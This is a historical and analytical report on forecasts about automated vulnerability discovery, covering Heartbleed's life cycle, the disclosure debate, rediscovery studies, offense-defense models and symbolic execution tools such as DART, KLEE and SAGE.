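# How forecasts about automated vulnerability discovery have held up, from symbolic execution to language models

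## How vulnerabilities are found and fixed, and how a forecast can be scored

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of computer programs to find security flaws in other programs. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make software do something its owner does not allow, such as reveal passwords or run a stranger's commands. An exploit is an input or program that uses such a flaw, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. This was long specialist work, but from the 2000s onwards researchers, companies and governments automated more and more of it, beginning with tools that calculate or guess the inputs that break a program. In the 2010s they built machines that competed in contests to attack and repair software without human help. In the 2020s they began using language models, which are AI systems trained on text and code that can read, write and run software.

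At each stage, people forecast how the new tools would affect attackers and defenders. Many of those forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. A fair comparison requires some knowledge of how flaws arise and disappear, because a forecast can be right about one part of that process and wrong about the next.

### The life of a flaw

In programming languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that a program reads and writes only the memory set aside for the job. A missing check produces a memory-safety flaw, which attackers value. The *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a list by the US non-profit MITRE, ranks writing outside the proper memory fifth, but this weakness accounted for twelve vulnerabilities with known attacks, more than any of the four ranked above it.

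Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, shows how a vulnerability goes from mistake to repair. OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs the events almost day by day. The project added the faulty code on 31 December 2011 and released it in March 2012. The code handled "heartbeats", short messages that one computer sends to check that another is still there. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the receiver returns the same data. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the real one, so a sender who overstated the length got back the data plus up to about 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret keys.

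Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found Heartbleed in March 2014, and Google patched its own servers before telling the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The flaw was then a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone knows about before a fix exists. Codenomicon, a security consulting firm, found it independently on 2 April. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found the flaw, they decided to publish a fix.

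A finder also has to convince others that a flaw is real, usually with a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrably triggers the flaw. The input can be harmless. Durumeric and colleagues tested servers across the internet for Heartbleed by sending a malformed heartbeat that patched servers ignore and vulnerable ones answer with meaningless padding. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to take something. That extra step was easy with Heartbleed, but for other memory-safety flaws it can be the hardest part of an attacker's work.

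The patch of 7 April 2014 added a simple check that discards any heartbeat whose stated length is too great. Attackers could also use the published patch to locate the flaw. The time to exploit, the interval between the disclosure or patching of a vulnerability and its first known use in an attack, was less than a day, and attempts eventually came from almost 700 sources. Durumeric and colleagues found no earlier attacks in traffic records from four sites, but those records are weak evidence about the rest of the internet.

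A patch protects only those who install it. All but five of the hundred most visited websites had installed it within 24 hours. Among the million most visited, 11 percent of the sites with encrypted connections were still vulnerable after two days, progress leveled off after about two weeks, and 3 percent were still vulnerable almost two months later. Patching rose by 47 percent when the researchers wrote to the operators of the remaining servers, so part of the delay was inattention. The patch also couldn't protect a site whose secret key had already been stolen. Only a tenth of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours replaced their certificates, which prove a site's identity, within the next month, and 14 percent of those kept the old secret key, which made the replacement worthless.

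Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, divide a vulnerability's history into five events: its introduction, its discovery, its public disclosure, the release of a fix, and the installation of that fix on the last affected machine. The order can vary, and some vendors release fixes without ever disclosing the flaw. The study measured the time from introduction to fix for 5,914 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities) in eleven open-source projects. The overall average was about four years, and project averages ranged from roughly two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, to seven in OpenSSL. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, was fixed after 27 months, much sooner than that project's average.

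The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If the mean lifetime is λ years, a share e^(−t/λ) of the flaws remains in the code after t years. With λ = 4, half remain after about 2.8 years and a fifth after about 6.5. The sample holds only flaws that someone found and fixed, so it cannot show how many others remain in the code.

Organisations have lately become slower to install fixes. CyberScoop reported that the more than 13,000 organisations studied by the telecommunications company Verizon fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon attributes this to the number of flaws organisations have to deal with, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. If that is correct, a tool that finds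 more flaws can add to the backlog of fixes waiting to be installed. Other flaws are held up earlier in the process. Hassan and Zhou (2026) assembled a dataset of open-source vulnerabilities that stayed unresolved or undisclosed for long periods.

### The same tools for attack and defence

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer aimed at OpenSSL would send heartbeat messages malformed in many different ways, including some that state a false length. It would also need a way to detect errors that don't cause crashes, since a program that reads a little too much memory often keeps running normally.

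Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser could trace the stated length from the network to the point where the program copies memory, and report that the program doesn't check the length before copying. Static analysis can cover code that no test reaches, but it raises false alarms that a person has to sort out.

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of specific values to calculate which inputs reach which code, so it can explore many paths at once (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, 2016). The heartbeat's length would be an unknown, and a solver, a program for logical and arithmetical problems, would work out whether any length leads to a read beyond the message. Researchers proposed the method in the 1970s, but it became practical only with much better solvers, according to the survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice*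 (2025).

Attackers and defenders both use these tools because both first need to find a place where the program misbehaves, and preferably an input that triggers the misbehavior. Defenders use that input to write a patch, while attackers use it to build an exploit. Fuzzing often needs no source code, which makes it useful to outsiders. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers as using fuzzing routinely and defenders as adopting it to find flaws before attackers do.

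An attacker may need only one useful flaw, while a defender has to find that same flaw, repair it without breaking anything, and get the repair onto every machine. But defenders have the source code and the right to change it. Much of the disagreement over automated discovery tools is about which side's advantage matters more, and showing that a tool finds flaws does not settle it.

### Four questions

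A statement such as "machines will soon secure our software" contains several forecasts, and some can come true while others fail. We can separate them by asking four questions.

Capability means what a tool can do and on what software. Contests often use synthetic vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the organisers plant to score tools on finding them. A tool that finds planted flaws in small, purpose-built programs may find none in a web browser. A forecast about "software" is therefore right on capability only if the tool works on software that people use.

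The cost of finding and fixing vulnerabilities includes labor as well as computer time. Someone has to set the tool up, sort its reports, discard duplicates and false alarms, and write the fixes, which can be expensive even when the search is cheap. Google (2024), which built many of the best-known fuzzing tools, wrote that development teams need constant pressure to run them and act on the results.

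Adoption measures who uses the tool outside the laboratory that made it. Manès and colleagues named Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft as companies that use fuzzing in their normal development work, yet Google described the resulting coverage as low. Both can be true because four rich vendors are a small part of the software industry.

Security outcome, meaning whether software users became safer, matters most and is the hardest to measure. Counts of discovered flaws are almost useless for measuring it. A count may rise because code got worse or because people searched harder, and Alexopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that it may fall only because people stopped looking. They prefer to measure the lifetimes of flaws, which depend less on search effort. By that measure, the introduction of fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory-related flaws, though the researchers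 ask for more research before anyone draws a firm conclusion. Their caution is sensible, because a new tool that finds very old flaws will raise the average age of the flaws fixed that year, which can make an effective tool look ineffective.

The decline in Android's memory-safety flaws doesn't prove that forecasts about discovery tools came true, because it may have another cause. According to Google, these flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put them below 20 percent for the first time a year later. Google gives most of the credit to writing new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent this kind of mistake, and says only that its work on older code may also have helped. Data on how long vulnerabilities last support this explanation. Five-year-old code has e^(5/λ) times fewer flaws per line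 than new code, where λ is the mean lifetime in years. That is 3.4 times fewer with a mean lifetime of about four years and 7.4 times fewer with one of two and a half, so the number of flaws shrinks once developers stop adding new ones. Google is judging its own programme, and the percentage can mislead, since in 2023 it fell while the absolute number rose slightly. But the US government also recommends memory-safe languages, which CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes as the most comprehensive remedy.

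### Five verdicts

On each question that a forecast addresses, it can earn one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Right | The event happened, at about the time forecast |
| Right but late | The event happened, but later than forecast |
| Right but early | The event happened sooner than forecast |
| Wrong | The time ran out and the event had not happened, or the opposite happened |
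| Too vague to score | Informed readers could defend opposite verdicts on the same facts |

"Late" means the event happened after the forecast date, and "early" means it happened before. A forecast gets no verdict if its date is still in the future. If the forecaster gave no date, the context sometimes implies one. For example, a warning that companies must change their habits at once implies a few years at most. A forecast that something will happen "someday" implies no date, so it can come true but can never be scored as wrong.

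Such scales have been used before. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how Richard Albright had eight experts grade a hundred technology forecasts from 1967 on a five-step scale, from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?". They judged about 45 percent accurate and disagreed most over the ambiguously worded ones. Dan Luu, who graded a series of well-known futurists, set one man's predictions aside as too vague. Setting predictions aside lets the vaguest forecasters escape a bad score, so a large number of predictions too vague to grade should count against a body of forecasts.

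### Hazards of judging old statements

The people who know a technology best often need to raise money for it, as when a programme manager seeks a budget or a founder seeks investors. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, a study of medical biotechnology, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that promises serve to gather resources and coordinate work, and that innovators are under pressure to inflate them until doing so starts to threaten reputations. Security research has the same kind of sponsors. Someone with a budget to defend may still forecast correctly, but their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they expected success.

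A stated goal also differs from a forecast, because it leaves open how likely success is. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, assesses every proposed programme with the *Heilmeier Catechism*, eight questions named after the director who wrote them. One question, "If you are successful, what difference will it make?", asks for a description of the world after success. Others cover risks, cost, duration and the tests that will show whether the project worked. Public descriptions of programmes tend to mix the answers to these questions. On its page for the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a 2016 contest between bug-hunting machines, DARPA expresses the hope that such technologies "may someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo". This is too vague to score as a forecast of security outcomes, because it is compatible with any outcome and sets no deadline. The task given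 to the machines, to find and patch flaws within seconds, is a claim about capability that anyone could check.

Selective citation also distorts the record of past forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* observes that believers in forecasting collect examples that look prescient, while sceptics collect blunders. Memorable lines are also repeated more often than cautious ones, so a newspaper may quote a bold sentence from a conference talk without the qualification that followed it. The best protection is to read the surrounding sentences in the original source.

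Forecasters are also poor judges of their own predictions. Brown and Michael note that people commonly redefine their old expectations to fit what happened. The inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 108 of his own 1999 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) rated the predictions true or weakly true in only 42 percent of their assessments, and a separate group of volunteers did so in 30 percent. The totals also differ because Armstrong divided the same book into 172 predictions. Splitting one statement into four questions can likewise distort a score, because a single bad guess may count as four errors.

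Few of the old statements included a date, and even fewer included a probability. Open Philanthropy contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The first is easy to check, but the second is not, because it is unclear what counted as reliable. Even a clear miss is hard to judge without a stated confidence. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if he claimed to be 50 percent sure, but overconfident if he claimed 90. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who compiled the 1967 list that Albright's experts graded, had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of it, and Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

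A score should also account for difficulty, because a forecaster can build a good record from safe predictions, such as that next year will bring more reported vulnerabilities. Open Philanthropy's solution is to compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight continuation of the trend. Hardly anyone recorded such a baseline, and hindsight is a poor substitute because a development that surprised everyone can look obvious ten years later.

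## The dispute over whether finding flaws makes software safer, 2004 to 2019

Most forecasts about discovery tools assume that users become safer when defenders find a flaw and publish a fix. Eric Rescorla looked for evidence of this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) and found very little. The dispute that followed applies equally to flaws found by people and by machines.

### Rescorla's argument

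A published fix can lead attackers to the flaw, as it did with Heartbleed. Rescorla therefore compared disclosing a flaw that nobody else knows about with keeping quiet about it. If the finder discloses it, attackers target machines that lack the patch. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless someone else finds it. In the worst case, an attacker finds it and exploits it in secret for a while before it becomes public and other attackers start exploiting it too.

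Disclosure reduces expected damage only if r × (S + P) > P, where r is the chance of rediscovery, S is the damage from secret exploitation and P is the damage after publication. This requires r to exceed 50 percent if S equals P, and 80 percent if S is a quarter of P. Rescorla expected P to be larger than S, because many more attackers take part after publication and many machines stay unpatched for months.

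To estimate r, he asked how fast a program's flaws run out. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people find them in random order, discoveries should become rarer as the program ages. The rate of decline gives the chance that someone will find a particular flaw within a year. If discoveries don't become rarer, the supply of flaws is practically endless and r is close to zero.

Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a US government index of known vulnerabilities, and estimated each one's age from the release date of the oldest version it affected. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 showed no reliable decline in discoveries. Among flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. The pooled data did show one, with half the flaws found after about two and a half years. Rescorla considered this a best case, because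 programs released during the period he studied could not yet have any old flaws, which made flaws in general look short-lived. One of his pooled estimates implies a 22 percent chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year and a mean lifetime of about four years, close to what Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in 2022 with much better records.

Even if someone eventually finds every flaw, disclosure might not be worthwhile, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now, a preference economists express as an annual discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent, discovery by an attacker would have to do society at least 12 percent more harm than discovery by a defender for disclosure to be worthwhile. At a rate of 12 percent, it would have to do about 52 percent more. Rescorla thought such large differences unlikely, since widespread attacks alert defenders and attackers'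 secrets tend to leak.

Most of Rescorla's simplifications favoured disclosure. He assumed, for example, that every second finder was an attacker and that patches never introduced new flaws. But he also assumed that people find flaws in random order, which worked against disclosure, and his estimate of r depends on that assumption. In June 2004 Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that needed more study.

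He suggested only moving some effort from finding flaws to educating users and responding to attacks, and he noted that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive. He made an exception for research on automatic discovery, which he thought might well be worthwhile. His paper therefore did not forecast that automated tools would fail, but its reasoning still applies to them, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch regardless of whether a person or a machine found it.

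### OpenBSD's old flaws

ICAT was a weak basis for measuring the age of flaws, because its lists of affected versions were often incomplete. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tried again with a single system and better dates. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD's flaws were not becoming rarer, those of less careful projects presumably weren't either.

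OpenBSD also keeps a public record of every change to its code. The researchers merged the project's own list of flaws with four public databases, then searched old versions by hand to find when each flaw entered the code and when someone fixed it. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and followed its flaws for seven and a half years through fourteen later versions.

Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 62 percent were already present in version 2.3. At least 61 percent of the lines in the final version had not changed since 1998, so the old code was not unusually flawed for its size.

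Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to put down to chance. Ozment and Schechter then tried seven models from reliability engineering, and one fitted the data acceptably. Using that model, they estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start of the study to one every 42 days at the end. They also estimated that 67.6 percent of the original flaws had been found, which would leave about 40 in the code.

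The decline was slow, however. Half of the original flaws reported during the study were found within 2.6 years, which is close to the 2.5 years in Rescorla's best case. The true median is probably longer because some flaws had not yet been found. The main difference between the two papers is that Ozment and Schechter could rule out the possibility of no decline at all, though only for one unusually careful project, while Rescorla could not.

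Ozment and Schechter had no measure of effort, so the decline might only mean that fewer people were looking for flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) lend this some support in *Software Security Economics*, where they found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. The OpenBSD decline did last, however. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox browser data, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

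### Sparse or dense

In a 2014 talk, the security analyst Dan Geer reduced the dispute to whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Repairing ten flaws makes an attacker's search much harder if the program has only twenty, but changes almost nothing if it has ten thousand, and the money would then do more good elsewhere.

Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, but the overlap between what independent searchers find helps indicate how many there are. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and one team has found 50 of them. About 5 percent of a second team's finds will match the first team's. If the program has only 100 flaws, about half of the second team's finds will match. The rediscovery rate, the share of one party's flaws that another party finds independently in a given time, is therefore useful evidence on both Geer's question and Rescorla's. It isn't conclusive,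 because the rate may also be low when flaws are few but very hard to find.

### Two measurements of rediscovery

Two studies measured rediscovery in 2017 to help answer whether a government that finds a flaw should keep it for spying or report it to the software's maker. Keeping it is more dangerous if others are likely to find it.

The RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on a private exploit-development group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the group's stockpile.

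In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, mostly serious, that people had reported to software makers. They found that, overall, 12.7 percent had been reported by at least two different parties. They put earlier estimates, mostly by-products of research on other questions, at between 1 and 9 percent.

| Study | Flaws | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private stockpile, over 90 days | 0.87% |
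| | Private stockpile, over one year | 5.76% |
| | Private stockpile, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL | 3.4% |
| | Chrome | 10.8% |
| | Firefox | 14% |
| | Android | 21.9% |

The figures for Chrome and Firefox are corrected ones. In the July 2017 version of their paper, Herr and colleagues relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, some of which marked repeated reports by one person or by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. Checking the records by hand lowered the rates for both browsers by about three percentage points. They still counted a flaw as rediscovered if both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found it, which is reasonable because attackers can run fuzzers too. The July version also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to one-third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The October revision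 dropped this thought experiment, so the one-third figure is poor evidence in this dispute.

The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. People who report bugs to Google often search the same code with similar tools, while the developers in RAND's study wanted flaws they could exploit and keep secret. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such developers look for different flaws and use different methods, since manual analysis often finds flaws that fuzzing misses. Each study's method also misses some rediscoveries. RAND could detect a second discovery only if it became public, so it counted a flaw held in two secret stockpiles as unique. Herr and colleagues could detect one only between the first report and the public announcement, because people have little reason to report a flaw again after that.

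The gap may also be smaller than it looks. RAND used an exponential model to estimate that flaws last 6.9 years on average, which implies that about 13 percent become known each year, more than twice the 5.76 percent in the table. This may be partly because 5.76 percent is a median over years that varied widely, so a few years with many rediscoveries hardly affect it.

Neither study measured how often a hostile state or criminal group finds the same flaw, which is what a government most needs to know. Herr and colleagues note that, of five serious flaws in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, someone else had already found one in use. They warn against relying on this 20 percent rate because nobody knows how representative the leaked flaws were.

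These rates support one part of Rescorla's argument, that rediscovery is uncommon. They are far below the 50 or 80 percent that disclosure would need in the examples above, but the required rate also depends on how much damage follows publication. At RAND's annual rate, disclosure reduces expected damage within a year if the public phase does less than about 6 percent as much harm as the secret one. At Herr and colleagues' overall rate, the threshold is about 15 percent. Software that updates itself within days might meet that condition, but equipment that its owners rarely patch almost certainly won't.

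The evidence on how dense flaws are in software is mixed. Ablon and Bogart took the low overlap between separate finders' discoveries to mean that flaws are dense, very hard to find, or both. The decline in vulnerability reports for OpenBSD suggests that sustained work can remove a noticeable share of the flaws in one body of code. These findings are compatible, since density may vary between programs and even a large supply of flaws can shrink.

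### When both sides search harder

Rescorla asked whether one more disclosure helps. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws, and concluded that the extra effort favours attackers at first and defenders later.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find a random selection of them. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws. When both search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so most of the attacker's finds remain usable. When both search a great deal, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, so few remain usable. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to an army defending a border, which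 leaves gaps for an invader when it is small but can hold the whole line when it is large enough.

They applied the model to automated discovery by treating better tools as an increase in both sides' effort. They called the short-term effect ambiguous, because automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the long run, they expected defenders to win decisively if they could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They gave no date or probability, so nobody can yet score this forecast as wrong. The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* makes a similar forecast for AI tools, but with trouble from slow patching in 2026 and 2027.

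The model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. The following illustration, which is the writer's own, adds the step of installing the fix. Each side independently finds each of N flaws with probability p, and a share d of the defender's fixes is installed. On an average machine, the attacker then has N·p·(1 − d·p) usable flaws. With N = 100, the results are:

| Share of fixes installed (d) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
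|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |

If every fix is installed, the attacker's position improves until each side has found half the flaws, then worsens. The turning point is at p = 1/(2d), where p is the share of flaws each side finds and d is the share of fixes installed. At d = 0.8, each side has to find 62.5 percent of the flaws before further searching helps the defender. At d = 0.5, the turning point comes only when both sides have found every flaw, and below that it never comes, so better tools keep helping the attacker.

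Real values of d range from 26 percent for the critical flaws in Verizon's study to about 97 percent for Heartbleed after two months. The measured rediscovery rates give a rough estimate of p, because in this model p is also the chance that the defender has found any given flaw in the attacker's stock. Every rate in the 2017 studies is below 50 percent, including RAND's 40 percent over 14 years. If those rates are a fair guide, both sides were still in the range where more searching by everyone helped attackers.

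The illustration also assumes that both sides' tools improve together. If only the defender's tools improve, the attacker loses usable flaws from the start, whatever the value of d, as long as someone installs the fixes. Early access to a new tool is therefore valuable to defenders.

The result also depends on whether the two sides find flaws independently. If they use similar tools and find exactly the same flaws, the attacker keeps N·p·(1 − d), which is zero when everyone installs every fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that some correlation helps the defender without changing the basic pattern. They reached the same conclusion about diminishing returns, which matter in practice because each new flaw tends to take more work to find than the last, as later research on fuzzing showed.

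A fixed supply of flaws is a stronger assumption. Programmers keep adding code, which brings new flaws that neither side has looked for. If programmers add flaws as fast as defenders remove them, defenders may never reach the turning point, however good their tools are.

Finally, the result depends on measuring the attacker's success by the number of usable flaws. An attacker who needs only one is hardly worse off with 9 than with 25. If there are 100 flaws, each side finds 90 percent of them, and every fix is installed, the attacker still has a better than 99.9 percent chance of having at least one usable flaw. That chance drops below one half only when each side finds more than 99 percent.

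## Symbolic execution and the hope of exhaustive testing, 2005 to 2015

A defender who wants to leave attackers no flaws to exploit has to find nearly all of them. Symbolic execution seemed to offer a way to do this because it can, in principle, check every path through a program. *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing in Practice* (Cadar, Godefroid and colleagues, 2011) attributes much of the technique's revival in the 2000s to better solvers, new algorithms and faster computers.

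### How the method works

This five-line program crashes on exactly one input:

```
1  read x
2  y = 3 * x + 7
3  if x > 1000:
4      if y == 6007:
5          crash
```

If x is a 32-bit number, a tester who picks values at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash on each try. Symbolic execution instead represents the input with a symbol, X, that has no fixed value. Line 2 sets y to 3X + 7. The program can take either branch at line 3, so the tool follows both paths and records a condition for each: X > 1000 on one, X ≤ 1000 on the other. Line 4 splits the first path again.

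The route to the crash, which researchers call a path, now has two conditions, X > 1000 and 3X + 7 = 6007. A constraint solver looks for a value that satisfies both and returns 2000. Anyone can then confirm the crash by running the original program on 2000.

### Path explosion

The example has three paths. A program with n independent two-way branches in a row has 2^n paths. Ten such branches give 1,024 paths, and 30 give about a billion. Sixty give more than 10^18, and a machine checking a million paths a second would take over 36,000 years to get through them. A loop whose number of repetitions is set by the input can have infinitely many paths, so in practice the user has to set a limit.

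Real programs with n branches have fewer than 2^n paths, because many branches don't depend on the input and many combinations are impossible. *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing*, a survey by two of the method's main developers (Cadar and Sen, 2013), describes experiments on medium-sized programs in which less than 42 percent of the executed statements depended on the input. Often, less than 20 percent of the branches that depended on the input could go both ways. Even so, a program with 300 branches, a fifth of which can go both ways, still has up to 2^60 paths.

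Tools can also merge paths by giving the solver one formula that covers both sides of a branch. If the branch is inside a loop that runs N times, merging can reduce 2^N paths to one. But the merged formula is harder to solve, and solving is already one of the method's main bottlenecks, according to Cadar and Sen.

Executing every line is far easier than executing every path. In a program with 60 independent branches, two inputs can be enough to reach every line, one that takes the "yes" side of each branch and one that takes the "no" side. Neither input would trigger a flaw that occurs only with a particular mixture of the two. Most published results are for line coverage, so even a score of 100 percent doesn't mean a tool has checked everything a program can do.

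### DART and the mixing of real and symbolic runs

*DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) presented a tool from Bell Labs that runs a program on ordinary values and on symbols at the same time. On the five-line program, it might start with a random value such as 5. The run ends at line 3, and the tool records X ≤ 1000. It reverses that condition, uses the solver to find a value above 1000, say 1001, and runs the program again. This time it records X > 1000 and 3X + 7 ≠ 6007. Reversing the last condition gives 2000, and the third run crashes. This mixture of concrete and symbolic execution became known as concolic testing.

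The real values are most useful when the solver can't solve a constraint. In an example from Cadar and Sen, a program compares x with the remainder of y × y divided by 50, and the solver can't handle the multiplication. If y is 7 in the current run, the remainder is 49, so the tool keeps y at 7 and sets x to 49. However, it may miss paths that need a different value of y. The tool can also use real values to get past library code that it cannot analyse, with the same risk of missing paths.

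Mixing concrete and symbolic execution therefore did not reduce the number of paths, but each run produced a usable test even if the search never finished. Two years after DART, its co-creator Godefroid wrote in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* that executing every feasible path "does not scale to large, realistic programs", and proposed analysing programs in pieces. In the abstract of a 2009 talk on DART, Sen, another co-creator, called path explosion a primary challenge in scaling the method up.

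DART's best-known result came from oSIP, an open-source library for a protocol used in internet telephony. DART found ways to crash 65 percent of the library's roughly 600 externally visible functions. That figure overstates the danger, because DART called each function separately and with arbitrary arguments. A crash may be useless to an attacker if no real program would pass the function the argument that causes it.

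### EXE and KLEE

*EXE* (Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2006), from Stanford, combined real and symbolic values differently. The tool began with input that could be "anything" and split the run in two whenever a branch could go both ways. It executed a statement normally if all its values were known and symbolically otherwise.

EXE also checked all the values that could occur on a path. Suppose a program reads entry number X from a table with ten entries. An ordinary test reveals an error only if X is out of range in that test. EXE used the solver to check whether any X allowed by the path's conditions was out of range. In *Automatically Generating Malicious Disks using Symbolic Execution*, Yang, Sar and colleagues (2006) applied the method to the code that reads file systems, which often handles disks from untrusted sources. The method produced disk images that crashed the Linux kernel when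 mounted.

Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) tested KLEE, EXE's successor, much more broadly. They ran it on all 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic commands of many Unix systems, such as those that list files or sort text. Using the whole collection kept them from choosing only the programs that suited KLEE. After about an hour per program, KLEE's tests had executed 84.5 percent of the lines, compared with 67.7 percent for the tests that the developers had written over fifteen years. The first 3,321 tests, without simulated operating system failures, reached 79.9 percent.

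KLEE found ten bugs in Coreutils, three of which dated from 1992 or earlier. Across 452 programs with more than 430,000 lines of code, it found 56 bugs that the researchers considered serious. But a user usually gains nothing by crashing a text-sorting command on their own computer, and the researchers described only one of the 56 bugs, in the kernel of a research operating system called HiStar, as a security vulnerability.

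Much of the engineering went into reducing the solver's workload. Discarding irrelevant conditions and reusing earlier answers cut KLEE's time on a sample of Coreutils programs from 300 seconds to 20. KLEE kept many unfinished paths in memory at once, with a peak that averaged 51,385 per program. It chose among them partly at random and partly by how close they were to lines it had not yet reached. The researchers wrote about 2,500 lines of code to imitate some 40 operating system services, so that a program's files could have symbolic contents.

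They also compared KLEE with random testing on fifteen of the programs, and KLEE did much better. When they gave the random tester 44 percent more tests, its coverage rose by only one percentage point, because it kept repeating the easy paths. But the random tester was a weak baseline because it generated its inputs from scratch. Practical fuzzers usually start from valid files, and later ones such as AFL also use each run to identify which inputs reach new code.

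Coreutils programs are small. More than half had between 3,000 and 4,000 executable lines, even counting the library code they use, while an office application has millions.

### SAGE at Microsoft

After Godefroid moved to Microsoft, he and his colleagues combined DART's method with fuzzing in a tool called SAGE, which they described in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008). SAGE starts with a valid file, such as an image, and records every condition that the program checks while reading it. It then reverses these conditions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place, and uses the solver to generate a file that satisfies each new combination. One slow symbolic run can produce thousands of new files. SAGE runs the program on all of them, then repeats the process with the file that reached the most new code.

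Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar (2013), in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*, give figures for one such run, in which a large Office application read a 47-kilobyte file. The program executed about 1.5 billion instructions. SAGE sent 25,958 combinations of conditions to the solver. The solver found solutions for 2,980 of them, and each solution became a new test file. The symbolic run and the solving together took about an hour.

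In the same run, SAGE dropped 193,953 conditions because they exceeded a preset limit, more than seven times as many as it tried to solve. SAGE succeeded on large programs partly because its makers had given up on checking everything. The limits kept the work manageable, but the researchers acknowledged that these limits could make SAGE miss bugs.

SAGE found roughly a third of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing, which feeds altered files to programs, during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so the other tools had already missed those bugs. The researchers were not allowed to publish the number of crashes, and all of the evidence comes from the people who built the tool. Still, Microsoft's product groups didn't have to use SAGE, and the company is unlikely to have kept running it for years if it found nothing. By 2013 it was running on an average of 200 machines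 every day.

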